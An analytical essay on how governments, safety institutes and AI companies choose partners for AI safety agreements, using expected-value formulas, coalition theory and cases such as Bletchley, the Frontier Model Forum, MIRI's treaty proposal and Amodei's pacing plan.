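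A partner may intend to keep its commitments but lack the capacity to do so. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A foreign institute planning joint tests with it would have reason to worry. But the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so anyone who judged it by its budget alone would have underestimated it.

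Exposure depends on what is shared as well as on the partner. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, list information that institutes could share at very low risk, such as how they set themselves up, which models they think need testing, and how they define an incident. They expect institutes to be more reluctant to share details of a model's architecture or techniques for drawing out its full capabilities. They put software for running tests in the very low risk group. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about shared infrastructure, but they had rivals in mind, while the network consisted mostly of friendly governments.

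Shared material can also reach more people than the sharer intended. Developers often give the American institute versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. A developer that trusts the institute is therefore also trusting other agencies. Anthropic has particular reason to ask which agencies are involved, since it is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

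Even a large payment by a partner can be weak evidence of its intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading AI companies, requires members to support its safety work financially for at least three years, according to its *Membership* page. A large company that planned to ignore safety could afford this as easily as a sincere one, so the payment isn't a costly signal.

An agreement may not be durable even if it formally survives a change of leaders, because the new leaders can renegotiate its terms. The American institute made its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under President Biden. They outlasted his presidency, but MeriTalk reported that the institute has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The institute's leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days, and the next one resigned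 after a few months.

Promises can also change while the leaders stay. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company eventually removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. Sam Altman was chief executive for most of those nine years.

How easily a partner can be replaced depends on what the chooser wants. An institute that wants to try a new test method could use a model from any of several developers, so it can turn down a developer that demands too much. If it wants to know what OpenAI's next model can do before release, it needs OpenAI's cooperation.

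### A formula for comparing candidates

Three numbers are enough for a rough comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the partner complies, *R* the risk that its compliance removes, and *L* the chooser's loss if the partner cheats. The value of the agreement is then

value = *p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Having no agreement is worth zero. *R* is the fall in risk, and *L* depends mostly on exposure. The partner's ability to deliver, what it has given up and the durability of its promise all affect *p*. Verification can raise *p* or reduce *L*. The chooser accounts for alternatives by comparing what an agreement with each candidate would be worth.

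Here are three invented candidates, with *R* and *L* in the same arbitrary units of harm.

| Candidate | *p* | *R* | *L* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 20 | 15 | −1.0 |
| C with verification | 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 5.0 |

Candidate A might be a careful developer with little influence, B a market leader with a mixed record, and C a hostile state. Without verification, B is the best partner, and an agreement with C is worse than none. If inspectors can catch violations by C early enough to reduce the loss from 15 to 5, C becomes the best partner, even though it is still the least trustworthy.

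In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had acquired, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. In December the companies agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI may not trust SpaceX any more than it did in August, but the protections probably reduce how much it stands to lose.

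Verification raises the value of an agreement with C by 6, but it is worth at most 1.8 to a chooser that can have only one partner, because that chooser could pick B instead, at 3.2. Verifying C is worth even less if the same inspectors could watch B. If they cut B's *L* by two-thirds as well, B would be worth about 4.3 and C would be only 0.7 ahead.

These results depend heavily on *p*, which is the hardest of the three to estimate. The next table gives the value of each agreement if the estimate of *p* is 0.1 too high or too low.

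| Candidate | True *p* is 0.1 lower | Estimate is right | True *p* is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| C | −4.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| C with verification | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A's value barely changes, because little depends on whether A complies. C's value without verification changes by 3.5 each time, which is enough to make a bad agreement acceptable. Even with verification, C loses first place to B if its *p* is below about 0.33 instead of 0.40. The partners that appear most useful therefore tend to be those whose value is least certain.

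Breaking *p* down can help. B's 0.6 might combine a 75% chance that B will want to comply with an 80% chance that it will be able to. If the chooser lent B trained staff and this raised the second figure to 95%, *p* would be about 0.71 and the agreement would be worth nearly 4.6. Lending staff may be easier than making B more willing to comply.

The formula also doesn't show that *p* tends to fall as *R* rises, because agreements with a large *R* usually require the partner to give up something valuable. Each proposed agreement therefore needs its own estimate.

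### Minimum requirements and weighted scores

Many organisations would make the same choice with a weighted score, as they do when comparing suppliers. They mark each candidate on each criterion, multiply the marks by weights and add up the results. Suppose candidates are marked out of 10 for reliability, benefit and safety of sharing. Based roughly on the figures above, A gets 9, 1 and 9, B gets 6, 4 and 7, and C without verification gets 4, 10 and 0.

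| Weights for reliability, benefit and safety of sharing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

Each set of weights ranks a different partner first, and the last set favours a partner that would leave the chooser worse off than no agreement at all. This is partly because of the weights and partly because a weighted score adds the criteria together, so it counts a benefit in full even if the partner never complies and the benefit is worth nothing. The formula avoids this mistake by multiplying the benefit by the probability of getting it.

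No benefit can make up for failing a minimum requirement. A chooser that refuses any agreement on which it could lose more than 10 would correctly reject C without verification and accept it with verification. If it instead required every partner to be at least 50% likely to comply, it would reject C even with verification and choose B, which is worth 1.8 less. It is usually better to set requirements for possible losses and verification than for trustworthiness, because the chooser can change the first two by changing the terms.

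Minimum requirements are the better rule when a loss would be permanent. An institute that makes twenty small agreements can accept that some partners will cheat, because the gains from the others make up for it. No such gains can make up for the theft of a frontier model's weights, so an expected value that simply subtracts that loss is misleading. Margalit's limit on compromise is also a minimum requirement, though it protects third parties rather than the chooser.

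Minimum requirements also help when those choosing a partner expect pressure. An official whose minister wants a deal with a particular company can raise that company's score for benefit from 6 to 8 without anyone noticing. It is harder to pretend that the company meets a minimum requirement for inspector access when the contract doesn't grant that access.

However, minimums exclude candidates quickly. If seven independent requirements each admit 70% of candidates, only about 8% pass all seven. Minimums also create sharp boundaries where the evidence is vague, so a candidate with an estimated *p* of 0.49 fails and one with 0.51 passes. When losses are small and recoverable, as with most incident notification, a chooser does better by trading criteria off against each other, preferably with the formula.

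A chooser can also combine the two rules by applying two or three minimums and then picking the candidate with the highest value among those that pass. Another option is to set different minimums for different kinds of access. Adan and colleagues proposed that full members of the institutes' network should have an established institute and strong cyber-security, because they would see everything the network shares. Newer participants would see only selected material. Adan and colleagues suggested that some Chinese researchers and organisations might take part with this limited access, even if existing members would not admit the Chinese government.

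### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It was worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

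The clause addresses the fall in risk well, since a race would be less intense if a leading developer dropped out. It addresses the factors that determine *p* much less well. OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or say who would judge whether a rival qualified. The only number in the clause is for the rival's chance of building AGI, not its chance of behaving well afterwards. The clause also leaves out exposure, although a rival that turned out to be careless could do enormous harm with OpenAI's help.

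Nobody in 2018 could have known which projects would exist or what help they would need, and few companies have ever promised to stop competing, under any conditions. But OpenAI was then a small non-profit with few customers, so its promise would have been much easier to keep than it is now.

OpenAI has not formally dropped the clause, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026, after its restructuring. But Euronews (2026) reported that the principles Altman published that April did not mention stepping aside. The principles described OpenAI as having become a much larger force in the world, and Altman wrote that the way to keep AGI from corrupting people was to share the technology broadly. Sharing the technology is a different response to the 2018 worry than stepping aside. A rival could still cite the charter when asking OpenAI to step aside, but it would be unwise to rely on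 it.

Some of OpenAI's other commitments have stronger backing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, notes that only the non-profit parent can appoint and remove the company's directors. The company must also consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, and a committee of the non-profit can require it to reduce risks. These provisions might outlast a change of chief executive. But they don't make it clearer which rival OpenAI would have to help, so the directors would have a great deal of discretion.

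### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum sets minimum requirements for membership. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations, and that it has review processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a release. As of June 2025, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

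The forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The forum chose this definition to admit more than the few companies with the best models. It still excludes a developer whose best model is no better than one widely used for a year, even if that developer is careless enough to be dangerous.

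In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, this includes ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. Such information could help an attacker, so it makes sense for the Forum to admit only companies with safety processes of their own.

The conditions are less suitable for an agreement to limit risky releases. They require only that a review "may" lead to a delay, so a company could weaken its pledge to pause, as four of the members did, and still qualify. They don't mention inspections or a penalty for a company that ignores its own safety rules. The members also fund the forum and fill its board, so a company that reported another member's failings would be reporting to a body they both help run. Since only companies with safety processes can join, the forum probably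 removes less risk than it would if careless developers could join too.

Three of its members have considered a more demanding body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that they wanted to model it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. That would improve verification, but the reports did not explain what the body could do to a member that failed an audit.

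### Testing agreements with governments

In May 2026, the American institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. They allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements are good for verification because testers can examine a model themselves, but they do less to reduce risk. NIST, the institute's parent agency, describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary and mentions no power to delay a release.

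The institute does not seem to require a good safety record, since it works with xAI, which ranked seventh of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index. This is sensible because a minimum safety grade would have excluded the developer whose models most needed outside testing. Tests are more likely to find something important at a developer that tests less thoroughly itself, and the institute loses little if xAI misleads it.

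Developers have a harder choice because they are the ones sharing something valuable. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this could lead the institute to soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought it might bring more prominence and money. A developer on bad terms with the administration might instead fear that officials would use test results against it.

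Secrecy about how models are tested makes the results less useful to other partners. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). If a foreign institute hears that a model passed, it can't tell whether the model would have passed the institute's own tests.

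Britain's institute also needs the developers' consent, but it has a larger budget and is probably better able to do the work it promises. It still has the same limitation, which is that it can tell a developer that a model is dangerous but can't stop its release.

### Whether criteria become excuses

There is a lot of truth in the sceptical view that governments and companies choose their partners for political or commercial reasons and then find criteria to justify the choice. The earlier table of weighted scores shows how easily one can make any of three candidates win, and the Frontier Model Forum's conditions fit the companies that run it. The US government renegotiated its testing agreements when its priorities changed, without any suggestion that OpenAI or Anthropic had become less reliable.

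Those choosing a partner can make it harder to excuse a preferred choice by writing down the criteria, minimums and weights before they discuss candidates. They can also ask what they would have to believe for their preferred candidate to rank first. For example, an official who prefers A to B has to claim that B would comply less than 48% of the time, or that B's compliance would remove much less risk than the estimate of 8. A critic can then ask for evidence for that claim.

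Another test is whether the decision changes when a candidate meets the criterion. OpenAI and SpaceX are rivals, and Altman has feuded for years with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, so OpenAI's concern about its terms of service could have been a pretext. OpenAI continued once it had stronger protections, which is some evidence that the concern was real. But the companies did not disclose the financial terms, and OpenAI may instead have continued because it got a better price.

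None of this helps if the chooser deliberately leaves out a criterion. Governments have good reason to publish their criteria, even when they keep the scores secret, because others can then notice if one is missing.

### Whether anyone can know the numbers

The other common objection is that nobody can know *p*, *R* or *L* for an AI agreement, so the formula only makes guesses look scientific. The record of military alliances supports this, because it can be used to defend very different values of *p*. Across two centuries of alliances, states kept their promises about two-thirds of the time, and at that rate an agreement with B would be worth 4.0. In one dataset, states kept their defence commitments after 1945 only 14% of the time, and at that rate the agreement would be worth −2.3.

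But the chooser can often decide without an exact number. A's agreement can never be worth more than 2, because that is all the risk it could remove. B's is worth at least 2 if B is more likely than not to comply. If the chooser is confident of *R* and *L*, it only has to judge whether B's chances of complying are better than even, and it doesn't need to know A's reliability.

Errors in *R* can matter just as much. If B's compliance removed 4 units of risk instead of 8, the agreement would be worth only 0.8 and A would be the better partner. In that case, the chooser should spend its time finding out how much difference B's compliance would make, instead of investigating B's character. People who refuse to use numbers still have to make these judgments, but others can't see them.

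The objection is strongest when the possible loss is catastrophic and unprecedented. Nobody has a sound basis for deciding whether the loss from a partner's secret training run is 15 units or 15,000, and at 15,000 no realistic value of *p* would justify the agreement. The chooser should then stop estimating and change the terms to cap the possible loss.

The chooser can limit its losses by sharing in instalments. If it splits its contribution to C into five equal parts and checks compliance before handing over each one, it might lose 3 instead of 15 when C cheats. The agreement would then be worth 6.2, even at a *p* of 0.4. Instalments work for access to data centres but not for test methods, because C could comply until it had all five parts of a method and then misuse them together.

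## One partner, a small group or everyone

Assessing potential partners one at a time can produce the wrong group, because the value of one partner's promise often depends on who else has made it. Suppose a safety institute wants developers to accept a common release threshold but has enough inspectors for only two. If it assesses each developer separately, it may choose the wrong pair.

| Partners | Fall in expected harm |
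|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 9 |

B and C are close rivals, and each will hold back a dangerous model only if the other does. A sells to different customers and keeps its word whoever else joins. A is the best single partner, but the best pair is B and C. An institute that signed up A first and then added a second partner would get 4 instead of 9.

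Nuclear testing was a similar case. In 1963 the United States trusted Britain far more than the Soviet Union, but an agreement between the two allies to stop testing in the atmosphere would have achieved little unless the Soviets also stopped.

Larger groups aren't always better. If a single breach would ruin an agreement and each member independently has a 90% chance of complying, the agreement has an 81% chance of surviving with two members and a 35% chance with ten.

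### Admitting the keenest first

Admitting members in stages is one way to build a group that is both large and strict. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that an organisation which starts with the states most committed to cooperation and admits the others later can end up with deeper cooperation than one that admits every state at once.

Suppose five governments want AI testing standards with strictness levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 respectively. They start at zero and change the standard one level at a time, each time by a two-thirds majority. If all five begin together, four must agree to each increase, so they stop at 4. If the three strictest begin alone, two votes are enough, and they reach 8. When the other two join later, three of the five members want to relax the standard, but three-fifths is less than two-thirds, so it stays at 8,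 twice as strict as if all five had begun together.

This works only if the latecomers would rather join at a strictness of 8 than stay out. A government that wants a strictness of 2 might never join, and if that government has the dangerous models, the founders' strict standard won't cover them.

Gilligan (2004) doubts that successful organisations are built this way. The founders of the world trade system let in some of the most protectionist states, including India in 1948, and the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members. He argues that adding members makes an agreement shallower only when every member has to adopt the same policy. If each can make its own commitment, as countries did with their tariffs, a reluctant member doesn't hold the others back.

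Both arguments can be right about AI, depending on what the agreement covers. Governments can report incidents in more or less detail, so there is little reason to exclude a less committed government. A common release threshold has to be the same for everyone, so the order in which participants join matters a great deal.

### Entry conditions as a test

Founders also need to know which candidates are committed. In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, Kydd (2001) applies his theory of costly signals to membership and argues that demanding conditions deter less committed states.

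His example is NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Candidates had to show democratic government, civilian control of the armed forces and settled relations with their neighbours. Hungary signed treaties with Slovakia and Romania in the mid-1990s, accepting borders that many Hungarians resented. A government that hoped to revise those borders would have found such treaties very hard to sign.

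NATO tests a country only once, before it joins. A quarter of a century after Hungary joined, a different Hungarian government delayed Sweden's entry for more than a year and a half, and the alliance had no good way to test Hungary again. A group that sets safety standards would do better to let members keep their access only while they comply.

Founders may also use conditions to favor their friends. According to Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, they tend to choose members by geopolitical alignment, and vague criteria let them demand more from rivals. A rival's failure to meet such criteria therefore doesn't show whether it is committed to safety. A precise condition, such as admitting outside testers before every release, is harder to abuse.

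### Why voluntary groups stay small

The economist Scott Barrett reached a much gloomier conclusion about voluntary groups in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his simplest case, identical countries decide how much to cut pollution. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2.

A country acting alone makes one unit of effort, because it would lose more than it gained by making another. The members of a group of *k* countries consider the benefit to all *k*, so each makes *k* units and the group makes *k*² in total.

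If one member leaves, the other *k* − 1 make *k* − 1 units each, and the leaver makes one. Total effort falls by

*k*² − (*k* − 1)² − 1 = 2(*k* − 1),

which is also the benefit the leaver loses. Its own costs fall from *k*²/2 to 1/2, so it saves (*k*² − 1)/2, or (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2. Leaving pays when the saving is larger than the loss:

(*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2 > 2(*k* − 1)

*k* + 1 > 4

*k* > 3.

| Members | Benefit the leaver loses | Cost the leaver saves |
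|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 |

No group larger than three is stable, however many countries there are. With ten countries, each gets 50 if all cooperate and 9.5 if none do. With a stable group of three, the members get 11.5 each and the seven outsiders get 15.5 each. Because the outsiders do better than the members, none of them wants to become the fourth member.

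Larger groups can hold together if benefits and costs follow a different pattern. But Barrett found that this happens mainly when full cooperation would add little to what countries would have done anyway.

AI differs from these assumptions in several ways, most of them encouraging. Few actors matter. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If two or three developers, or two governments, account for most of the danger, a ceiling of three hardly constrains cooperation.

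They also differ greatly. In Barrett's model, a party that leaves can assume that the others will carry on with slightly less effort, but if OpenAI left a pact with Anthropic, the pact would end. Each company therefore has to weigh its gain from leaving against the loss of the whole agreement.

The benefits of safety may not be linear either. MIRI warns that one incautious project outside an agreement could cancel out the members' restraint. If nobody is safe until every dangerous project stops, the last one to stop contributes more than all the others, and a member that leaves a complete group loses its own protection. The situation is then an assurance game again, in which a large group can be stable, but the group is harder to start because the first few members get almost nothing for their sacrifice.

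Barrett's model is too optimistic for AI in one respect. In the model, a party that leaves the agreement saves only its own effort, but a developer that left a pact could also take customers from those who stayed. MIRI adds that firms in countries outside a pact would lobby their governments to stay out, and that a few researchers moving to such a country could speed up its AI work considerably.

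### Penalties and rewards for outsiders

Barrett's result changes if staying outside carries a penalty. A country that leaves a group of *k* gains the cost it saves minus the benefit it loses, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. For a group of ten, that gain is 31.5, so a penalty of that size is enough to keep everyone in. Divided among the nine remaining members, the penalty is 3.5 each. An equally large reward for membership, such as access to something outsiders can't have, works just as well.

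Threatening trade sanctions doesn't hurt the members if nobody leaves. If somebody does, the remaining members have to be willing to impose the sanctions, which usually hurt both sides.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that an agreement can start with some countries and grow to include all of them. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. But chemical companies were developing substitutes. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

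### MIRI's treaty

MIRI's proposed agreement to halt work towards superintelligence relies on penalties and rewards more than any other current plan does. MIRI argues that rivals might want a treaty because superintelligence is a threat to all of them, and the treaty's rules are meant to make joining better than staying out.

The United States and China would have to join, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control essential parts of the chip supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to etch them. MIRI thinks if these countries and their close allies joined, nobody else could produce comparable hardware.

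| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Rewards for joining | Supervised use of the members' computing clusters for beneficial work; technical help and shared costs for poorer countries |
| Penalties for staying out | No advanced chips or equipment to make them; bans on importing the country's AI services; if necessary, sanctions and visa bans |
| Response to a forbidden project, inside or outside | Sanctions, then cyber-attacks on the project, then seizure or disabling of its hardware |
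| Leaving | Twelve months to help neutralise the country's large chip clusters; still subject to force afterwards if it races for superintelligence |

Members would also forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, and could demand an inspection within 24 hours when they had credible grounds for concern.

Chips are a good basis for penalties because they wear out and become obsolete, so a country that can't buy new ones falls further behind each year. The rules on leaving deal directly with Barrett's problem, because a country gains nothing by leaving if it has to give up its chips.

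The plan is convincing for countries like Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, which depend on American or Chinese technology. It is much less convincing for the two founders, the United States and China. Neither could seize the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, and a great power that had decided to race would be unlikely to spend a year dismantling its clusters first. MIRI acknowledges that members may abandon the agreement and race too if they doubt they can stop a project. The agreement would therefore have to rely on mutual interest and verification to hold between the two founders.

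MIRI compares the penalties in its proposed agreement to the treatment of North Korea and Iran, and hopes the agreement will have at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is a good precedent for keeping a technology from spreading, and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the only multilateral approach with a strong record on powerful military technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with that failure, but MIRI thinks it could not survive a single failure with superintelligence.

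Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those they impose on smaller states. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, in which one organisation would control the most advanced AI. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to tell which approach is most feasible.

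### China at Bletchley

The first big argument about whom to include came before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited China, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing used AI to control its people and that Britain should work on the technology with its allies. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power.

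Britain ran something close to two summits. On the first day, China's vice-minister of science and technology attended, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with more than two dozen other governments. On the second day, a smaller group of allied governments and leading developers, without China, backed plans for governments to help test new models before release.

This was a sensible division. The declaration contained no secrets and required nobody to change anything, so China's presence put little at risk. Testing could reveal weaknesses in models and in national defences. Truss's objection was stronger against cooperation on testing than against the declaration, and the reverse was true of Sunak's answer.

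The drawback is that China joined only the part with no obligations. Its signature broadened the declaration and gave later talks something to refer to, but it didn't restrict any Chinese developer.

### The network of safety institutes

Later cooperation followed the model of the smaller Bletchley group. At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done.

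The network's initial members were mostly friends and, as the theory would predict, began with what friends can easily share. Adan and colleagues described the early network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a single organization, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions.

The proposed tiers would help prevent newcomers from watering down the standards. Core members would vote. Associates could join working groups but not vote, and companies could only observe, to limit their influence over those who test them. In the example of the five governments, the standard stayed at 8 because changes needed two-thirds of the votes. Denying the late entrants a vote would protect it even more reliably, though a large state might refuse to join on those terms.

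The network's size also complicates sharing test results. Governments would learn more if the institutes shared them, especially as only some institutes have access to the models. But a developer may trust the UK institute without trusting all ten members, and Adan and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared more widely.

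### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves another kind of small group. Its six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) share a home government, and that government brought them together.

The accord neither penalizes leaving nor rewards staying, so by Barrett's reasoning a group of six should be unstable. It may hold anyway because it requires so little of its members, which is the less encouraging way Barrett gives for a large group to survive.

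The accord's membership also doesn't match the danger well. Nvidia mainly sells the chips the other members use to train their models. It would be very useful to a group that wanted to deny chips to outsiders, but the accord doesn't use it for that. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer is a member.

### Amodei's three steps

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei set out a sequence that starts with one company and ends with the world. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are safe, without stopping training.

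The first step is for each frontier developer to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors already work this way inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei wants governments to require its competitors to do the same.

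In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that this could mean checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to pass agreed tests before its developer built on it. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

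In the third step, democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some will be much harder than others.

The sequence is much like Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's. The most eager party moves first, then those most like it, and the hardest cases come last. The first step would also make the later ones easier, because evaluators already inside a company could check whether it kept a limit agreed with its rivals.

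The value of the first step depends on how independent the evaluators are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A rival asked to rely on the findings of an evaluator with such ties could reasonably want a different one, even though the ties don't prove that the evaluator would hide anything.

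Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). These endorsements commit them to little, particularly when each person can have a different version in mind. Altman's promise that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators is better evidence of willingness to cooperate, because outsiders can see whether it happens.

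The two governments that matter most were much less receptive. Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance.

China's reaction points to a weakness in the order of the steps. Poland met NATO's conditions because it badly wanted to join, but China has its own developers and little wish to enter a group it had no part in designing, whose founders would be trying to deny it chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had made a similar criticism of an essay Amodei wrote in June, in which cooperation again meant mainly an alliance of democracies. He could answer that China will negotiate more seriously with a united group than with a dozen separate companies. That may be true, but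 a country that expects a bad bargain can also use the time to build its own chips.

### The competition-law problem

The second step could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output.

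Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a promise to slow down as a limit on output, and would then probably find it illegal even if the safety reason was compelling. The firm cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court did not accept that competitors could decide for themselves that competition was too dangerous, and AI developers would be making a very similar argument.

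Developers can reduce the risk by changing what they agree on. Holland & Knight thinks a court would look very differently at a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. American law already gives joint research some protection. But Amodei wants to change the timetable. His first step avoids the problem because a company can admit evaluators without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

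Competition law also rules out many of the measures that would keep a group of companies together. Governments can use export controls to deny chips to a country outside a treaty, but if developers and a chipmaker agreed to cut off a rival that refused to slow down, it would look like an illegal boycott.

Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. According to The American Conservative, the result would be a cartel, with rules that only large, established companies could afford. This concern has some merit, because companies that agree to slow down can also save money by doing so, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or savings.

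Regulation would deal with more of the problem than a waiver. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that the most effective way to pace development is to regulate every American frontier company, since that includes the unwilling ones. Under a law, no company could stay out and profit from the others' restraint. A law also isn't an agreement between competitors, and companies may even lobby for it together. Legislators could exempt small firms by applying it only to the largest training runs, though it would still burden any company trying to catch up with the leaders. Karpf agrees that regulation can change companies' incentives but objects to letting the industry police itself. A law written by the legislature would meet that objection better than a waiver.

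### Whether to leave the most dangerous party out

The case for exclusion is that a group of committed members can agree on more. They can share test methods they would never show a rival, and no reluctant member can veto a strict rule or demand a weaker one. These benefits also give outsiders a reason to earn a place in the group.

The case against a small group is that the greatest danger may lie outside it. Suppose three careful states each pose a danger of 2 units and a fourth, hostile state poses a danger of 40. A strict agreement among the three halves their danger, which removes 3 units. A looser agreement among all four would cut the danger from each state that complies by a tenth. If the careful states are sure to comply and the hostile one complies with probability *p*, the looser agreement removes an expected 0.6 + 4*p* units, which is more than 3 if *p* is above 60%.

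That assumes the hostile state behaves the same whether or not it is invited. Kydd's article on NATO is largely about why it might not. Enlargement built trust among new and old members but damaged trust with Russia, which saw a hostile alliance moving closer. If exclusion made the fourth state race a little harder and raised its danger by 5%, or 2 units, the strict agreement would remove only 1 unit on balance. The looser agreement would then be better at any *p* above 10%.

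Those left out may also form their own group. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and it has courted developing countries that were not in the institutes' network. China would probably have wanted such a body anyway, so exclusion explains only part of this. But a second group with its own tests and definitions would make a common standard harder to reach later, even if both groups were sincere.

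Supporters of exclusion can reply that an invitation doesn't guarantee better behaviour. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration and kept racing. An adversary inside the group can also delay decisions while it learns what the others know.

When the two agreements can cover different subjects, a chooser can make both. In the example, the strict agreement among three states and a loose one with the fourth would together remove 3 + 4*p*, more than either alone. Bletchley worked roughly like this, and the United States now tests models with its allies while discussing an incident channel with China.

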